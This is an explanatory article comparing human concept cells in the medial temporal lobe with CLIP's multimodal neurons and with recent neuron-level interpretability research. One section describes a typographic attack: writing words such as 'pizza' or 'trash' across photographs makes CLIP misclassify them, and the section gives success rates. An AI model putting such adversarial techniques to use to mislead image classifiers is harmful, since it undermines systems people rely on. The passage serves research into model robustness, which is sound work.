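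The shuffling creates a problem that Arruda and Quian Quiroga do not raise. In the network's later layers, the ten photographs of one celebrity lie close together. A neuron that represented only that person, however abstractly, would also produce a dense patch of firing there, so a region on such a map is weak evidence that the neuron does not represent a concept. But Cao and colleagues also found regions on maps made from earlier layers, where the photographs of one person are scattered, and on a map of strangers with one photograph each.

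The objection about timing fails as stated, because the 438-millisecond response that Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue is too late for visual processing comes from neurons that responded to a single celebrity. Feature neurons responded after 264 milliseconds, and neurons that followed associations responded after 387. This order is consistent with the MTL first receiving a description of a face and then identifying the person. Still, visual signals reached the MTL after about 150 milliseconds in the 2026 object study, which leaves time for memory to affect even the feature neurons.

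Arruda and Quian Quiroga also suggest that conceptual ties among the faces explain the regions. That could be true of the 21 neurons whose responses fitted both looks and association. It probably doesn't explain the responses to strangers and computer-generated faces, because the patients knew nothing about them.

Feature neurons probably exist, but there is little evidence that their regions predict responses to new faces. They also cannot replace concept cells as an explanation, because no region on a map of faces contains an aeroplane or the letters of Halle Berry's name. Cao and colleagues accept that both kinds of neuron exist and propose that feature neurons provide the basis for concept neurons. A direct test would be to find neurons that respond to a region of the map and show participants the written names of the people whose faces fall within it.

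### One person in two stories

A neuron that responds to a person in every situation cannot, by itself, distinguish two memories of that person. In rats and monkeys, hippocampal neurons often change their firing when the surroundings or the task change. Human neurons might do the same through conjunctive coding, in which a neuron responds to a combination, such as Jackie Chan at a waterfall, rather than to Chan in general.

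In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues looked for such neurons among 737 units in nine patients. In each session they chose two people or places, at least one of which had made a unit respond, and wrote two stories about each. Every story had four pictures, which gave the time, the place, the person and what happened. In one, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets Chan, who likes the narrator's colourful shirt. The patients learned the four stories and then told each one from memory when they saw its first picture. They went through this cycle 10 to 15 times.

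Of the 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. Only one of these 33 also responded differently to the two stories. During learning, the same photograph of a person appeared in both stories, which would favour identical responses. But during recall the patients saw no picture of the person, and none of the 22 units the team could test responded differently to the two stories.

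The other 704 units matter too, because a neuron that represents Chan at the waterfall might not respond to a plain photograph of Chan. None of them distinguished the stories during learning. At the 1% significance level, about seven should have done so by chance, so the test was probably stricter than it appears and may have missed weak effects. The results from a decoder that used every unit's firing are better evidence. It identified the person or place correctly 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, when guessing would give 50% for each.

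The experiment is good evidence against a code in which each story activates as large a share of neurons as a familiar object does, but it is little evidence against a much sparser code, which it could have missed. Waydo and colleagues estimated the share for a familiar object at 0.23% to 0.54%. At that rate, 737 units and four stories should have yielded roughly 7 to 16 story-specific responses. At the 0.06% that Magyar and Collins estimated for the majority of hippocampal neurons, which rarely respond, the expected number is only about two.

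Other researchers have reported conjunctive neurons in people. When participants imagined unique episodes and later recalled them, hippocampal "index" neurons were active both times for particular episodes. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that these studies compared learning with recall on only one trial and never tested two memories of the same person. The second objection is serious because, if Chan appears in only one episode, a neuron for Chan and a neuron for the episode fire at the same times. This makes the index results ambiguous but does not rule out index neurons. Quian Quiroga also led the two-story experiment, so a replication by another laboratory would be valuable.

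Rey and colleagues suggest that the brain represents a meeting by activating the assemblies for the person and the place together. Their patients learned to tell the right story for each cue, so something in their brains distinguished the two stories about Chan. It might be the combination of assemblies that fire together, or neurons that the electrodes did not reach.

Recordings during sleep also suggest that concept neurons carry the contents of an episode. Niediek and colleagues wrote stories around 6 to 12 pictures that had made their patients' neurons fire, had 17 patients learn the stories in the evening, and recorded 1,415 units overnight. In slow-wave sleep, which many researchers link to memory storage, concept neurons for the story's items fired again together, especially during ripples, which are brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus. The neurons fired at intervals that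 could strengthen the connections between them, which could help bind the items into one memory.

The order in which the neurons fired did not match the order of the story. In rats, place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular spot, can replay a route in sequence. According to Niediek and colleagues, the difference arises because the human neurons already responded to their items before the patients learned the story. The next morning, the patients still recalled 94% of the items in the correct order, so their brains must have stored the order in some other way.

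## Multimodal neurons in CLIP and later AI models

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues reported neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written names, two months after OpenAI announced the model. Team member Nick Cammarata drew the comparison with the human neurons, and the team framed the paper around it.

### How CLIP matches images with captions

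An artificial neuron is a small calculation inside a program. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The resulting number is its activation, the closest equivalent to a firing rate. The neurons are arranged in layers. In an image model, the first layer takes in pixels, and each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it. Training adjusts the weights.

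CLIP has an image side and a language side, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million images with captions. Each side turns its input into a list of numbers. The match between an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their lists, *u* and *v*. This is u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During training, the program scores every image in a batch against every caption in it, then adjusts the weights so that true pairs score higher and false pairs score lower.

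CLIP's image encoder learns to detect whatever helps match a picture to its caption, without separate labels for what the picture contains. For news photographs, this often means identifying the people in them. Words that appear in a picture are also good clues to its caption, which is probably why CLIP learned to recognize written words.

### Spider-Man, Donald Trump and *Friends*

Goh and colleagues studied a late layer of the image side, which has 2,560 neurons in their main model. They used feature visualisation, which starts with an arbitrary picture and changes its pixels step by step to raise one neuron's activation. A neuron that responds to several kinds of picture tends to produce an unreadable blend, so they steered the process towards a theme such as faces or text. They also searched a large set of images for those that activated the neuron most, and tested it on English words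 drawn as pictures.

These methods show only what a neuron responds to most strongly. For a few neurons, the team therefore also took equal numbers of images from each level of activation and labelled them by hand without seeing the level. They used each neuron's value before the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, so they could also see which images lowered its activation.

The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the word "spider". It also responds to real spiders and other characters from the films. The Donald Trump neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump and to "Make America Great Again" hats. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. When the team tested it with photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone, its activation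 roughly followed how closely people associate each figure with Trump.

CLIP has no exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, but its neuron for the television series *Friends* responds to her. The parallel with the human Jennifer Aniston neuron is loose, because that neuron did not respond to the whole cast.

### Are the neurons as selective as their names?

The researchers named each neuron after looking at what activated it. For the Trump neuron, they labelled about 650 images. More than 90% of those that raised its activation over 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump, so the name fits the neuron's strongest responses better than its weaker ones. As with the human recordings, a strict threshold for counting a response makes the neuron look much more selective than a loose one does.

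A neuron's weaker responses can be to different things than its strongest ones. One neuron for East Africa responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations are far more common and mostly depend on the ethnicity of people in the picture, so a description based only on the top images would be wrong.

Other neurons respond to things that have little in common except spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The team judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that each made sense, and the team could not make sense of the remaining 6%. The sample is a better guide than the famous examples to how many neurons are interpretable, though with only 50 neurons, the true share could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

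CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons, not a dedicated neuron for each person. The Trump neuron, for example, responds weakly to Pence, and that response is part of how the model represents him. By Bowers's definition, the Trump neuron is not a grandmother cell, because it contributes directly to representing someone else. Goh and colleagues also reject that term, and they are wary of "concept neuron" because it might lead people to read too much into the resemblance. They compare the neurons to topics, which cover things that tend to come up together.

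### Why a written label misleads the model

CLIP can sort pictures into categories by adding up evidence from its neurons. A simple classifier that used an average of only three neurons per category placed the right answer among its top five guesses 56% of the time. With 1,000 categories, five random guesses would include the right answer 0.5% of the time.

A neuron that responds to both a thing and its name sends the same signal for either, so the model's later stages have little information about whether the picture contained a pizza or the word "pizza". For one photograph of a chihuahua, the model's top label was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. After the researchers wrote "pizza" across the photograph eight times, the model assigned "pizza" 83.7%.

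They call this a typographic attack, and they tested it on 1,000 photographs. Adding the word "trash" made the model classify 95% of them as waste containers, "shark" made it classify 62% as great white sharks, and "$$$" made it classify 36% as piggy banks. The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. A handwritten note stuck to an object can also fool the model.

People have a milder version of this problem. In the Stroop test, they are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. Unlike CLIP, they can take longer over a hard case. The human recordings also suggest that the brain has ways to tell a name from a picture, since many units respond to the name later or not at all.

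### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The test with written names is comparable, since the patients saw the names on a laptop screen and CLIP receives them as pixels. CLIP takes in no sound, so it has no counterpart to spoken names, though Goh and colleagues suggest that its language side might loosely correspond to hearing a word. "Multimodal" is still a weaker claim for CLIP than for the brain, because a neuron on CLIP's image side never receives the caption, whereas some MTL neurons fire to both a face and a voice.

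Concept cells and CLIP's multimodal neurons both respond to things that look nothing alike but are linked by experience. One human neuron fired to an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, and CLIP's Trump neuron responds to political slogans. CLIP needs a huge set of captioned images to learn such links, and its weights stay fixed after training, so it does not learn a new link when shown two people together. In Ison and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, human neurons began to respond to a new item within a session. CLIP therefore does not model the rapid learning that Quian Quiroga considers the main purpose of concept cells.

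Experimenters can show an artificial neuron millions of images, while a patient sees about 90, and they can change the neuron's activation to find out what it does. To test neurons for emotions, Goh and colleagues gave the model a blank image, raised one neuron's activation, and confirmed that the corresponding emotion word became a better match for the image. No one has done the equivalent with a concept cell, so the evidence that such cells contribute to recognising or remembering a person remains indirect.

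### Comparing the models with brain recordings

If CLIP resembles the MTL, its activity should help predict recordings from the MTL better than the activity of a network trained only on pictures or only on text. Leila Reddy, one of the 2005 team, tested this with Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022). They used brain scans of five people who had each seen 50 images 35 times. For each of the 1,225 pairs of images, they measured how much the two patterns of activity in the hippocampus differed. They did the same for each network and correlated its differences with the brain's.

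Multimodal networks as a group matched the hippocampus better than vision-only or language-only networks did, but the difference between CLIP and ResNet, a vision-only network of the same design, was not significant. The signal was also weak. Across the whole hippocampus, the five people's patterns did not agree (the average correlation was −0.01), so the team kept only the 30 most active voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. They chose 30 because agreement peaked at that number. This choice does not favour any type of network, but it means the result depends on very little data.

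Gabriel Kreiman, also of the 2005 team, worked on *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2024), which used electrodes instead of a scanner to record from seven patients aged 4 to 19 while they watched feature films. Multimodal networks predicted activity better than networks trained on one kind of input at an average of 141 of the 1,090 recording sites (13%). The best control compared two networks with the same design and training images, only one of which had also learned from captions. But a site whose activity is better predicted by the network trained with captions may respond to the meaning of a picture without combining pictures with speech.

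In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP's image encoder with two networks of the same design, one trained with single-word labels and the other on images alone. In four sets of brain scans, CLIP explained some activity in the visual cortex that neither of the others could. However, CLIP's training set was much larger, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study found a smaller advantage after matching the training images.

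Their evidence from 33 stroke patients is harder to explain in this way, because the networks were the same for every patient. The more intact the connections between a patient's visual cortex and a language area on the left side, the better CLIP matched the visual cortex (correlation 0.41) and the worse the images-only network did (−0.50). The same connections on the right side made no difference. This is good evidence that language affects how the visual cortex responds to pictures, but concept cells are in a different part of the brain.

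A network may not need training on pictures to match brain areas that respond to meaning. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used scans of 17 people who thought about 180 concepts, presented as sentences, pictures and clouds of related words. Both language-only models and models also trained on pictures predicted brain activity better in areas that responded consistently to a concept in all three forms. However, every picture came with the concept's written name, so some of the consistency could come from reading the same word each time.

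None of these studies can show whether the brain and CLIP have similar single neurons. Like the scanners, the electrodes in the film study picked up the combined signal of many cells. The statistics can't show this either. If a hundred neurons each responded to one person, their activity could be mixed so that every neuron carried a little information about everyone, while the distances between the activity patterns for different people stayed the same. A comparison of those distances would then give the same score whether or not the neurons were highly selective.

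In *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026) recorded single units while people listened to podcasts. They compared the responses with attention, a mechanism in language models that adjusts the representation of each word by adding a weighted mixture of the words around it. Their preprint, *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, reports that the response to a word also resembled a weighted sum of that word and its context, and that the weights correlated with those in a language model.

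A reviewer of the preprint, in *Open reviews* (2026), found the results generally believable but some of the effects small. The reviewer's main worry was that nearby words in speech tend to be related, so activity that tracks one word will also correlate with its neighbours, even if the hippocampus does not combine them. The team's comparison with shuffled words does not rule out this explanation, because shuffling breaks up the relations between neighbouring words. The correlation with attention weights is harder to explain this way.

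The result contrasts with the two-story experiment, in which neurons responded to a person the same way in both stories. A word's context in a sentence may affect hippocampal neurons differently from the story in which a person appears. A similar weighting of words does not imply that a language model has concept cells.

### Why researchers left single neurons, and why some returned

CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *multimodal neurons*, says that the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron, and that the model did not seem to combine simpler neurons such as "California" and "city". The researchers suspected that CLIP stored the information as a direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons.

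Researchers came to focus on directions because a network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are active at a time, they can share neurons with little interference. Researchers call this superposition. To recover the concepts, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each pattern of activity as the sum of a few directions from a long learned list.

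If networks share neurons in this way, grandmother cells should be rare. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for them in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records from a hospital emergency department and treated diagnosis codes as the concepts. For each neuron *i* and concept *j*, they found the share p(i,j) of all neurons that carried at least as much information about the concept. They then calculated:

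selectivity(i,j) = −log p(i,j) / Σ_c [−log p(i,c)]

The sum runs over all the concepts, so a neuron that stands out for only one of them scores 1. Most neurons were not selective. The highest score was 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. Even this score may overstate the neuron's selectivity, because a shorter list of concepts tends to raise the score, just as a small set of pictures makes a human neuron look more selective.

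By late 2026, some researchers had begun to doubt that superposition was as common as the field believed. One was Cammarata, who had drawn the comparison with the brain in 2021 and now worked at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisited an older image model with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, without changes to its size or training images, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% had one main function.

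Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one and gradually came to detect the others. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". CLIP's neuron for Philadelphia and Philip may have developed similarly. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how broadly one defines a single function and on how many weak activations one includes.

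In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak activations matter by removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in another Qwen model. The model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Resolving the dispute over human neurons would require the same kind of test, to find out whether the brain uses the weak responses that Valdez and colleagues counted. A result from a language model cannot answer that question, but it shows that a network can contain many weak responses and depend on them very little.

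Most single neurons do not hold a whole fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But to make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. This is closer to Quian Quiroga's assemblies of overlapping neurons than to a grandmother cell. Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a readable neuron may carry only part of what the network represents.
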